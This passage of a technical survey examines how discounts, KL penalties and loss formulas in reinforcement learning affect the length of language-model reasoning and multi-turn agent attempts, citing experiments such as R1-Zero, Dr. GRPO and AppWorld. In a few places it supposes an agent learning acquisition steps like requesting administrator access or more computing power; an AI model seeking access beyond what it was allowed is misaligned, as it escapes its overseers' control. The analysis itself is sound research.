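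The imbalance lasts if the system discards attempts that began too many updates ago. This age limit acts as a second cap, and it can exclude an attempt that is well within its token and turn limits. The same problem could arise if a developer starts more attempts than an update needs and stops once enough have finished.

Some systems avoid part of this problem. DeepSeek's system can suspend an attempt when other work needs its processors, save the attempt's complete state and resume it later, so it doesn't lose long attempts to interruptions. Composer 2's training system updates the model in the middle of an attempt, which keeps the later tokens closer to the current version.

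The early tokens of a long attempt still come from an older version of the model, and setup usually happens early. PPO's limit on changes in a token's probability might therefore reduce the credit for setup steps more than for later steps, even in systems that discard nothing. It is unclear how much either effect matters in large training runs.

### Room for setup under the limits of 2026

Token limits for agents have grown far more than those in many mathematics experiments. The 15,000 tokens of setup in the worked example exceed ReSPO's limit of 8,192 tokens and would use 46% of the 32,768 tokens that Zhou and colleagues allowed. They would use only 1.5% of the one-million-token context that DeepSeek allowed in some of its agent training. DeepSeek reports that performance on very long tasks kept improving as it extended the context to this length.

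Turn limits can be similarly high. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) allowed its search agent up to 128 actions per attempt so that it could explore enough. Others raise the limit during training. Baronio and colleagues increased Kevin's token limit per response from 16,000 to 22,000 after 30 steps. A model that reaches the limit early in training may therefore have more room for preparation later.

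*DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, suggests when a step cap stops affecting results. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 completed 17.0% of tasks within 25 steps, 34.3% within 100 and 35.7% within 181. It completed no more between 200 steps and the limit of 300. A 25-step cap would have removed about half of its successes, a 100-step cap about 4% and a 200-step cap none. These figures describe one model at test time, and a model trained with longer episodes might have used the extra steps better.

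The largest limits now barely constrain a setup phase of a few dozen turns. But the developers of some leading open models also penalize length within those limits. According to Lamb and colleagues, Moonshot AI trained a separate version of Kimi K3 for each effort level, with a reward that drops sharply once an attempt exceeds that level's budget, and then combined the versions into one model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* applies its per-token penalty to agents as well as to single responses.

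Whether setup is worthwhile under DeepSeek's rule depends on the effort level. In the earlier worked example, setup breaks even at a flat penalty of about 0.0017 per turn. The penalty at a low effort level could easily exceed that, while a high level could reduce the penalty for the same preparation to almost nothing. The penalty counts only reasoning tokens, so an agent isn't penalized for waiting an hour for a program to run.

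## Per-token KL penalties as a cost on extra steps

A KL penalty can make long attempts score lower than short ones even when γ = 1, there is no length penalty and the token limit is generous, because extra steps can add to the total penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### How the penalty grows with length

Write hₜ for the prompt and everything before token t. In the early RLHF recipes, a response y to a prompt x scores

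R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β Σₜ log [π(yₜ|hₜ) / π_ref(yₜ|hₜ)]

where r is the terminal reward, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The term for a single token can be positive or negative. Suppose that at some point the reference model would write A with probability 80% and B with probability 20%, and training has changed these figures to 90% and 10%. Writing A incurs a charge of log(0.9/0.8) = 0.118 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while writing B earns a refund of 0.693. The trained model writes A nine times out of ten, so the average charge is 0.037. This average is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they are identical. If the divergence averages d nats per token over a response of T tokens, the expected penalty is

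β × d × T

In the earlier worked example, 30 turns of setup add 15,000 tokens and raise the success rate from 70% to 75%. If tokens diverge by 0.01 nats on average, a figure chosen only for illustration, the setup adds 150 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalty for this is 0.15, three times the 0.05 gained from the higher success rate. At β = 0.0001 the penalty is 0.015, and the route with setup again has the higher expected score. The table lists the expected score of each route, including the penalty on the 5,000 tokens that both routes need.

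| β | Direct route, 5,000 tokens | Setup route, 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| 0.0001 | 0.695 | 0.730 |
| About 0.00033 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 0.001 | 0.650 | 0.550 |

Failed attempts incur the penalty too, so it resembles a flat charge per step more than a discount.

A KL coefficient suited to short outputs can't be reused unchanged for agents. OpenAI's 2020 summarization project used β = 0.05. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the total penalty would be 0.024 for a 48-token summary and 10 for a 20,000-token agent attempt, far more than a pass-or-fail reward could offset.

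In practice, the divergence would vary with β instead of staying at 0.01 nats. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several values of β. Larger values gave the same training reward at a lower divergence. The table therefore probably overstates the penalty at high β, because the model would learn to prepare in ways that stay closer to the reference model.

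### A price on departing from the reference model

The penalty depends on how much the trained model's behavior differs from the original model's, so extra tokens add to it only where the two models differ. If training raises the probability of a routine token from 98% to 99%, the expected penalty is about 0.003 nats. If training instead raises the chance of requesting administrator access at some point from 1% to 90%, the expected penalty is 3.8 nats, about the same as for 1,200 routine tokens. An acquisition step that was rare before training can therefore add more to the penalty than several turns of ordinary work.

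Text that the model reads doesn't add to the KL penalty. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the divergence over an agent's complete interaction, including the tool results. The environment responds the same way to a given command whichever model issued it, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio. When an agent reads a long manual or waits for a slow program, only the tokens it writes to do so can add to the penalty.

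The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a known form, which Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use as the basis of a training method:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, whatever its length. If the reference model writes correct long responses three times as often as correct short ones, the best policy keeps that ratio. Among equally successful policies, a very small β therefore favours the one closest to the reference model, whereas a very mild discount favours the one with the shortest responses.

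The formula also gives the smallest divergence needed for perfect success. At β = 0.001 the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, so incorrect responses have almost no probability, and the best policy is effectively the reference model restricted to its correct responses. If the reference model succeeds with probability p, the divergence of this policy is −log p for the whole response. At p = 0.7 that is 0.36 nats, whether the response has 5,000 tokens or 20,000, and the KL penalty is less than 0.0004.

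Setup can therefore take fewer than the 150 nats in the worked example. Those nats come from small changes spread over thousands of tokens, such as different wording, and most of these changes may not be necessary for success. A real model will usually make some of them anyway, because it has no exact estimate of how each token affects the chance of success.

The size of the total penalty in practice is uncertain. Brantley and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics by four methods and measured KL divergences of 0.07 to 0.17. Their notation indicates that these figures are for whole responses. If so, the penalty at β = 0.001 was below 0.0002 and could hardly have influenced length. If the figures are averages per token, the penalty on a 1,000-token response would have been 0.07 to 0.17 at the same β.

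By the same reasoning, if the reference model does something in a fraction q of its attempts, a policy that always does it has a KL divergence of at least −log q from the reference model.

| How often the reference model does it | Divergence needed to do it always, nats | Cost at β = 0.001 | Cost at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of attempts | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| 5% of attempts | 3.0 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
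| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.014 | 0.69 |

The KL term barely penalises preparation when the reference model already prepares at length. If the reference model prepares in 95% of attempts, a model that always skips preparation must diverge from it by at least 3.0 nats, while one that always prepares can diverge by as little as 0.05, so the penalty favours the longer route.

At the coefficients now common for reasoning models, the penalty only weakly discourages even very unusual acquisition steps. At β = 0.001, a step that the reference model takes once in a million attempts would be worth taking despite the penalty if it raised the success rate by more than 1.4 percentage points. Its rarity would still hinder training, because training can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries. Each R1-Zero training step used 512 attempts, so such a behaviour would appear about once in 2,000 training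 steps.

### In the reward or in the loss

PPO for language models traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO, as Lambert notes, normally adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. These two approaches produce different updates, and only subtracting the penalty from the reward discourages longer responses.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain the difference by splitting the exact gradient of the expected penalty into two parts. If kₜ is the estimated divergence at token t,

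∇E[Σₜ kₜ] = E[Σₜ ∇kₜ] + E[(Σₜ kₜ) ∇log π(y|x)]

The first part of the gradient adjusts the model's probabilities at each token of the response. The second raises or lowers the probability of the whole response according to its total penalty. Putting the penalty in the reward gives only the second part, and putting it in the loss gives only the first, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the random choice of tokens.

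Suppose an agent's first command begins a 30-turn setup. If the KL penalty is in the reward, training lowers the probability of that command in proportion to the penalties on all 15,000 tokens that follow. If the penalty is in the loss, the command's penalty depends only on how the model differs from the reference model at that point, and the penalties on later tokens don't count against it.

The choice of estimator matters as well. The simplest, K1, is the log ratio in the formula for R. K3 adds a correction:

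K3ₜ = π_ref(yₜ|hₜ)/π(yₜ|hₜ) − 1 + log [π(yₜ|hₜ)/π_ref(yₜ|hₜ)]

According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT used K1 and DeepSeekMath used K3. In the example with tokens A and B, K1 is 0.118 for A and −0.693 for B, while K3 is 0.007 for A and 0.307 for B. Both average 0.037. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and tends to be less noisy, but two estimators with the same average can give different gradients.

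Using K1 in the loss adds noise but has no effect on average, because the first part of its gradient is zero in expectation. Shah and colleagues found that this noise could destabilize training, and that stable runs gave results similar to runs without a penalty. A configuration file can therefore list a positive β even when the penalty isn't working.

K3 in the loss pulls each token's probabilities towards those of the reference model. Training with it was stable, although its gradient isn't that of the intended penalty. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested, from 0.05 to 1. Its gradient contains an extra term that pushes the token probabilities away from the reference model. When the two models are still similar, this term nearly cancels the intended pull, and most of what remains is the penalty for continuing to write in places where they differ.

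*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the K3 estimate in the loss by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated the response. The paper calls the resulting gradient unbiased, which is right for the divergence at each token. The correction still doesn't penalize a token for divergence at later tokens, because each estimate covers only one token.

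| Form of the penalty | What a token is charged for | Does a longer attempt cost more? |
|---|---|---|
| K1, summed in the reward | Its own divergence and that of later tokens | Yes, if the extra tokens diverge |
| K3, summed in the reward | The same on average, but with a faulty gradient | Yes, but training collapsed in tests |
| K1, averaged over the response in the reward | The response's average divergence | Not for length as such |
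| K1 in the loss | Nothing on average | No |
| K3 in the loss, original or corrected | Its own divergence | Not directly |

Averaging the penalty over a response stops it from growing with length. If the reward subtracted β times the average divergence, 20,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each would incur the same penalty as 5,000. A model could also lower its penalty by padding the response with familiar text, which would dilute the average. When the penalty is in the loss instead, the choice between a sum and an average affects how strongly each token is pulled toward the reference model. The original GRPO formula, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* retains, averages within each response, so the pull on each token is weaker in a long response than in a short one. Neither a sum nor an average in the loss penalizes the decision to write more tokens for the divergence those tokens add.

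### Fixed and refreshed reference models

With a fixed reference model, a new behaviour incurs the penalty for the rest of training. If developers periodically replace the reference with the current model, the penalty covers only changes made since the last replacement. *DeepSeek-R1* reports replacing the reference every 400 steps, which divided R1-Zero's 10,400 steps into 26 periods. Once the model has learned to prepare at length and a replacement has copied that habit into the reference, the model can keep preparing with almost no penalty, and the KL term instead penalizes it for dropping the habit.

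Ayoub and colleagues combine a discount with a KL penalty to keep the discount from shortening responses too quickly. They warn that a model under pressure to be brief can collapse, learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason. They compute the penalty against a reference model that they update regularly, so responses can shorten gradually but not all at once.

### What happens when developers remove the penalty

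Hu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Open-Reasoner-Zero with different combinations of a KL penalty in the reward and a KL penalty in the loss. The version with neither had the best average score on three benchmarks, and its responses grew the most. They also report that both penalties slowed training and used computing power. In a separate test on a Llama 3.1 model, the best run again had no KL penalty in the loss, and in early experiments a KL penalty in the reward had noticeably harmed reasoning.

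These results are consistent with the KL penalty acting as a penalty on length, but also with a simpler explanation. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from a base model that had not learned to reason at length, so long reasoning was a departure from the reference model. Any effective KL penalty would have discouraged it, including one in the loss that doesn't penalize early tokens for divergence at later ones.

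In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the reference model already wrote long solutions. The researchers began with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Models in this series average more than 10,000 tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME. The researchers trained it with a K3 loss at β = 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint with a 16,000-token limit, using either the same β or β = 0.

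With the penalty, the divergence fell rapidly towards zero, and the AIME score stopped improving much once the model had become similar to the reference again. The researchers therefore used no KL loss in any of their released models. Since the reference model already reasoned at length, the penalty probably held back learning in general rather than length specifically. The reference also stayed fixed between the two stages, so the penalty in the second stage still applied to progress made in the first. Updating the reference between stages might have avoided part of the problem, but the researchers didn't test this.

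He and colleagues also point out that when every attempt in a group succeeds, the advantages are all zero, but a KL loss still pulls the model back toward the reference model. They removed such groups from training, partly to keep the penalty from gaining relative weight.

In Shah and colleagues' mathematics tests, where the model learned only from fresh attempts, a lower β generally gave better results. Training without a penalty worked best in a test on predicting program inputs and outputs. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.05, a K1 penalty in the reward outperformed a K3 penalty in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. However, the mathematics runs limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so these comparisons provide little evidence about long preparation.

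The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from attempts by older versions of itself. In a number puzzle with attempts up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable. Runs with a coefficient of 0.005 stayed stable, whether the penalty was K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Large agent-training systems are often asynchronous, so their developers have a reason to keep some KL term even if they don't want to discourage length. Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

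### Recipes with and without a KL term

Reasoning-model projects were already moving away from the KL penalty in 2025. DAPO's developers left it out to give the model more room to explore and to save memory. Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo also omitted it and reported strong results. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also improved their models substantially, so the penalty doesn't prevent reinforcement learning from working. By December 2025, the Prime-RL training library appeared to have removed its KL loss.

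Several recipes from 2026 also drop the KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason between tool calls, sets β to 0. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* writes out the penalized objective for agents but then sets the coefficient to 0, citing other recent work. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics, dropped the penalty because the developers' two H100 processors didn't have enough memory for both the model in training and a reference model.

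*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 in its experiments with language models on grade-school mathematics. In smaller controlled tests, its GRPO baseline uses a coefficient of 0.04 and measures divergence from the model version that generated the current batch of attempts. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end, and its error rose during training. Because the reference model is so recent, the penalty limits the size of each update but does not continue to discourage behaviour the model has already learned.

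Removing the penalty also means that training no longer favours the reference model's habits when responses earn equal reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as the penalty coefficient β approaches 0, the best policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference model could produce. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is exactly 0, the objective no longer refers to the reference model, and training may erase abilities the model had before.

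Some developers vary the strength of the KL penalty by task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different strengths. It also uses an explicit length penalty for reasoning and agent tasks. Because its KL term is in the loss rather than the reward, the length penalty is the part of the reward that penalizes a long setup phase more than a short one.

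## Experiments on reasoning length

With γ = 1 and no penalty for length, a model can write as many tokens as its limit allows without lowering its reward. Mathematics problems with a single checkable answer are the simplest test of whether models use this freedom. During training, responses to such problems often grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Experiments suggest that some of this growth improved accuracy, while some was a by-product of how the algorithms compute their updates.

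Reasoning tokens can serve as setup steps, as when a model tries a second method before settling on an answer. But as Yang and colleagues explain, each action in this setting only appends a token to the text. Extra reasoning can't change the problem, the answer checker or anything else outside the response, so these experiments don't test whether training teaches a model to acquire resources. Training can also discover longer reasoning more easily than resource acquisition, because random variation makes some answers longer than others, while a model might never try to open an account or request more computing power.

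### Growth without a discount

R1-Zero, from early 2025, is the best-known case. Its reward covered only correctness and format, yet its average response length rose steadily over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model increasingly checked its earlier work and explored alternatives, and that its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one stage.

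Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI raised the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536. The old limit had probably been cutting some attempts off. Part of the jump may have required no learning, because such attempts could now continue and earn a reward.

Hu and colleagues observed similar growth in Open-Reasoner-Zero, using PPO on models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In one run, reward and length both began to rise faster around step 680. They were less closely linked in the largest model, whose response length fluctuated while its reward kept rising.

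Hu and colleagues also looked at responses containing any of five phrases associated with reflection, such as "wait" and "recheck". The correct ones were longer than the average response, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model used more thinking time to reach correct answers. But a longer response has more chances to include one of the phrases, so this result could appear even if length did not improve accuracy.

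*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that length and accuracy rose together in most of the open base models it tested. After 80 training iterations, DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses had grown from about 300 tokens to over 1,200, and its performance had more than tripled. *SimpleRL-Zoo* also reports that unstable training can make a model repeat itself until it reaches the context limit. A rising average length can therefore reflect more reasoning or more repetition.

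### Open-Reasoner-Zero's tests of λ and γ

Hu and colleagues compared two values of λ, the parameter that controls how much PPO's advantage estimates rely on the value function. At λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.8, and response length stayed stable. At λ = 0.95, the reward rose more slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. In a test on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, λ = 1 was again part of the best combination.

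Fatemi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a λ below 1 is critical for robust training, because at λ = 1 the effect of errors in the value function can grow in proportion to response length. This is a worst-case bound, however. When λ and γ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the error in a token's advantage is just the error in the single value prediction made just before that token. Hu and colleagues also trained at a much larger scale, with 8,192 responses per update and tens of thousands of problems, while Fatemi and colleagues often used four or eight problems. Noise that averages out in the larger setting could harm training in the smaller one.

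There is much less evidence on γ. Hu and colleagues state that values below 1 penalized long-term reward, shortened responses and made it hard to improve final performance, but they don't give the values they tried or plot the results. The exact value matters because in a 10,000-token response, the first token would receive about 10⁻⁴⁴ of the final reward at γ = 0.99, but 99.9% of it at γ = 0.9999999. A bad result with the first setting would be weak evidence about the second.

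### Training with a very mild discount

Ayoub and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, compared GRPO with and without a discount on four models. For an attempt with K reasoning tokens, the reward was

R = γᴷ × r_correct + r_format

where r_correct is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and r_format is a separate reward for following the required format. The discount did not count the tokens of the final answer. Discounting the whole response had reduced accuracy by about 0.5% to 1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model had sometimes omitted required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

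The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens. MATH, AMC, AIME and Olympiad contain competition-style problems, and Minerva contains quantitative questions in science and mathematics.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Length, γ = 1 | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
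| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
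| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Discounting shortened responses in every comparison, by 13% to 43%. Phi-4's responses shrank by 33% to 43% on its four tests, while its accuracy rose on three and fell slightly on the fourth. The large accuracy gains on AMC 2023 may be partly due to chance, because the test has only 40 problems and ten percentage points equals four problems.

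The undiscounted models were therefore writing many unnecessary tokens, but undiscounted training may not have caused this excess. The models could already have been wordy before that training, and at γ = 1 the objective doesn't reward removing harmless words.

Two design choices help explain why accuracy matched so closely. Ayoub and colleagues tried several discounts and reported the model with the shortest outputs among those whose training accuracy equalled or exceeded that of the undiscounted run. They also adjusted the number of attempts where necessary so that both methods processed similar numbers of tokens. This made the amount of computation comparable, but the discounted model may have learned from more attempts at each problem. However, they had tuned the other settings for the undiscounted runs, which could have put the discounted ones at a disadvantage.

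Ayoub and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K using several discounts, with 1 − γ ranging from 0.0000001 to 0.0000005 in their plot. Lower values of γ shortened responses but could reduce accuracy. The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to the trade-off in their theory, where a strong enough discount makes a short, less reliable answer worth more than a long, reliable one.

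That explanation doesn't fit such small discounts. At γ = 0.9999995, a correct response that used the full limit of 1,536 tokens would keep 99.92% of its reward. Losing even 0.1 percentage points of accuracy would therefore lower the discounted objective by more than shorter responses could raise it. A larger loss of accuracy must come from how training optimizes the objective.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likely cause, because it magnifies small differences in length when every attempt in a group succeeds. If the lengths in such a group have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and γ = 0.9999995, the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.00005. An attempt 100 tokens shorter than average still gets an advantage of about +1, which is as large as a typical advantage for a correct answer.

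Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the same attempt would get an advantage of about +0.33, or +0.09 at γ = 0.9999999. The advantage would then depend on the size of the discount, but the pressure to be brief would still be far stronger than the objective implies. Groups in which every attempt succeeds are also common on a test as easy as GSM8K.

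### Three explanations of long answers

Ayoub and colleagues' results show that models can write more than they need to, but they don't explain why responses grow during undiscounted training. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | Conditions | Where the extra length should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning improves accuracy | Problems that benefit from more work | In responses generally, as accuracy rises |
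| The loss under-penalizes long wrong answers | Each response's loss is divided by its own length | Mainly in wrong answers, even after accuracy levels off |
| The advantage estimator favours length after failures | PPO with λ below 1 and negative rewards | On problems that the model almost always fails |

#### The loss formula

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's loss formula lengthens wrong answers. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 4,000, both have an advantage of −1. The original formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token receives a penalty of 0.001 in the short answer and 0.00025 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the first steps of the long answer only a quarter as much. Among correct answers, the formula favors shorter ones because each of their tokens receives more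 encouragement.

They found the same division by length in the PPO code of five open-source projects, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that developers carried it over from pre-training, where every sequence has the same length, so dividing by it introduces no bias.

Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, divides the loss by a constant instead of by each response's length, and omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Researchers compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 or 0.

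Response length rose at first along with the reward under both algorithms. As the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO, with about the same accuracy. A Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training showed a similar difference.

This is the clearest evidence that distinguishes the first two explanations. The loss formula appears to cause much of the late growth, especially in wrong answers, but it can't explain the early growth that occurred without it. Under Dr. GRPO, the expected update closely follows the undiscounted objective, so training favours longer responses only if they succeed more often.

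However, longer responses may succeed more often for reasons other than deeper reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that an unsuitable prompt format can badly hurt a base model's performance before training begins. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, averaged 33.1% on five benchmarks with no special format and 7.9% with the format used for R1-Zero. Some early growth in response length could come from a model learning to write complete solutions in an unfamiliar format.

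Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response increases both the sum of the token terms and the length that divides it, so the division doesn't simply make the loss smaller. They are right about the value of the loss, but Liu, Chen and colleagues' argument is about the update to each token, which does shrink as the response grows. Fatemi and colleagues rely on a similar effect in one of their theorems, which shows that the first token of a short correct response usually gets more reinforcement than the first token of a long one.

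Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that this bias may have helped make R1-Zero's responses grow longer. But the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a unit and doesn't divide by its length, so whether R1-Zero's training contained the bias depends on how DeepSeek-AI implemented the objective.

#### Training on right and wrong answers separately

If wrong answers cause much of the excess length, a model trained only on correct answers should produce shorter outputs. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested this with an iterative fine-tuning method, and the version trained on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than the version trained only on correct ones. The paper attributes the difference to disproportionately long wrong answers and warns against treating length as a sign that a model has learned to reason.

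This result suggests that training against failures lengthens reasoning, but it doesn't show how. Such training could also teach a model to keep working when its first attempt looks doubtful, which might improve accuracy.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) examined whether the length bias could distort comparisons between training on correct answers and training on wrong ones. It repeated its experiments with the corrected loss and found the same performance trends. The bias therefore seems to affect response length more than accuracy, which is consistent with GRPO and Dr. GRPO reaching similar accuracy.

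#### The advantage estimator

The third explanation comes from Fatemi and colleagues' analysis of PPO, which predicts that negative rewards favour longer responses when λ is below 1. Their training run on four unsolvable problems fitted this prediction. When they trained the same model with GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems, responses instead shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

Under GRPO, a group of identical failures has advantages of zero, so only the KL penalty affected the model. The contrast suggests that failure lengthens responses only when the algorithm turns it into a negative signal. The reason for the collapse is less clear. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty, but the reference model wrote long responses, and a model that stayed identical to it would have incurred no penalty.

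They also trained on three sets of four AIME problems that the model could sometimes solve, with initial success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. On every set, under both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. The reward contained no length penalty, so undiscounted training can shorten responses as well as lengthen them.

The choice of starting model may explain much of the difference from R1-Zero. Fatemi and colleagues started with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that already averaged about 12,000 tokens on AIME problems, whereas R1-Zero started as a base model that had not learned to reason at length. If very short and very long responses both fail more often than those in between, training on success alone would lengthen R1-Zero's responses and shorten the distilled model's.

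In a longer PPO experiment on eight problems, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4% because a gain of 12.5 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions outweighed losses of 1.2 to 3.2 points on the three mathematics benchmarks. Fatemi and colleagues chose the saved version of the model partly for its short responses.

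The scoring may have contributed to the shortening. A wrong answer in the required box scored −0.5, while a response with no boxed answer scored −1. A response that reached the token limit before giving an answer would therefore have received the lowest score, so the scoring penalized very long responses even at γ = 1.

Responses in Open-Reasoner-Zero grew even though none of the conditions for the estimator effect was present. Training used λ = 1 and rewards of 0 and 1, and Hu and colleagues had removed from the data problems that a model never solved. But the code divided the loss by response length, so the loss formula remains a possible cause. Neither explanation rules out that longer reasoning also helped.

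### Changes in practice by 2026

The two algorithmic biases have become less common since these experiments. *PrAg-PO* reports that most training libraries now average over all the tokens in a group. Yang and colleagues (2026) find that nearly all methods assign credit from the full return instead of relying on a value function's later predictions. This avoids the estimator effect, which occurs only when λ is below 1. But *DeepSeek-V3.2*, from December 2025, still averages within each response, so the loss bias persists in large-scale training.

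Other training choices can still lengthen responses for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, Zhou and colleagues' programming model reached its token limit on almost every attempt because they excluded unfinished attempts from the training of both PPO networks.

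## Experiments on multi-turn agents

An agent with tools can use extra steps to change its surroundings as well as to reason for longer. For example, it can look up how an app works, log in to an account or build a test environment before starting the task. Several studies have trained such agents with different discounts per turn, and their results appear to conflict. Training without a discount raised the success rate by 3 to 14 percentage points on tasks in simulated apps, but lowered it by almost 3 points in a simulated household.

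### AppWorld with and without a discount

Ma and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 AppWorld tasks. They capped each attempt at 50 turns and used no KL penalty and no length term in the reward. They repeated each training run three times and tested the agents on 168 new tasks.

ProCredit, the paper's method of rewarding progress as well as success, computes an advantage with two parts. The first compares the attempt's total score with the scores of other attempts at the same task. The second, which is the only part that depends on γ, takes the return from a given turn onward and subtracts the average return over all turns of all attempts at that task.

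They also tested GiGPO, which compares turns that start from the same state and normally uses γ = 0.95. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Model | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit | 4B | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 71.5 ± 0.5 |
| ProCredit | 9B | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 78.2 ± 2.6 |
| ProCredit | 35B | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| GiGPO | 4B | 64.5 ± 3.8 | 64.7 ± 5.1 |
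| GiGPO | 9B | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| GiGPO | 35B | 57.0 ± 3.3 | 74.4 ± 5.2 |

For ProCredit, the gap is about two standard errors at 4B and about three at 9B and 35B. The smallest gap could be due to chance, but the pattern across sizes and methods probably isn't. Ordinary GRPO, with a terminal reward and no discount, completed 66.3% of tasks at 4B, 72.8% at 9B and 75.0% at 35B. ProCredit with the discount did worse than this simpler method at 9B and 35B.

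Agents trained with a discount also made shorter attempts than GRPO-trained agents, by 9% at 4B and 20% at 9B. ProCredit without a discount produced attempts about as long as GRPO's. Ma and colleagues then sorted the test tasks by how often GRPO-trained agents solved them.

| Model | Difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
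| 4B | Medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B | Hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B | Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B | Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B | Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Success fell most on medium and hard tasks. On hard tasks, the 9B agent used 23% fewer turns and solved half as many tasks. Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed steps these tasks required. They also describe success on easy tasks as almost unchanged. This is true of the 4B agent, but the 9B agent's success fell by 6.6 points.

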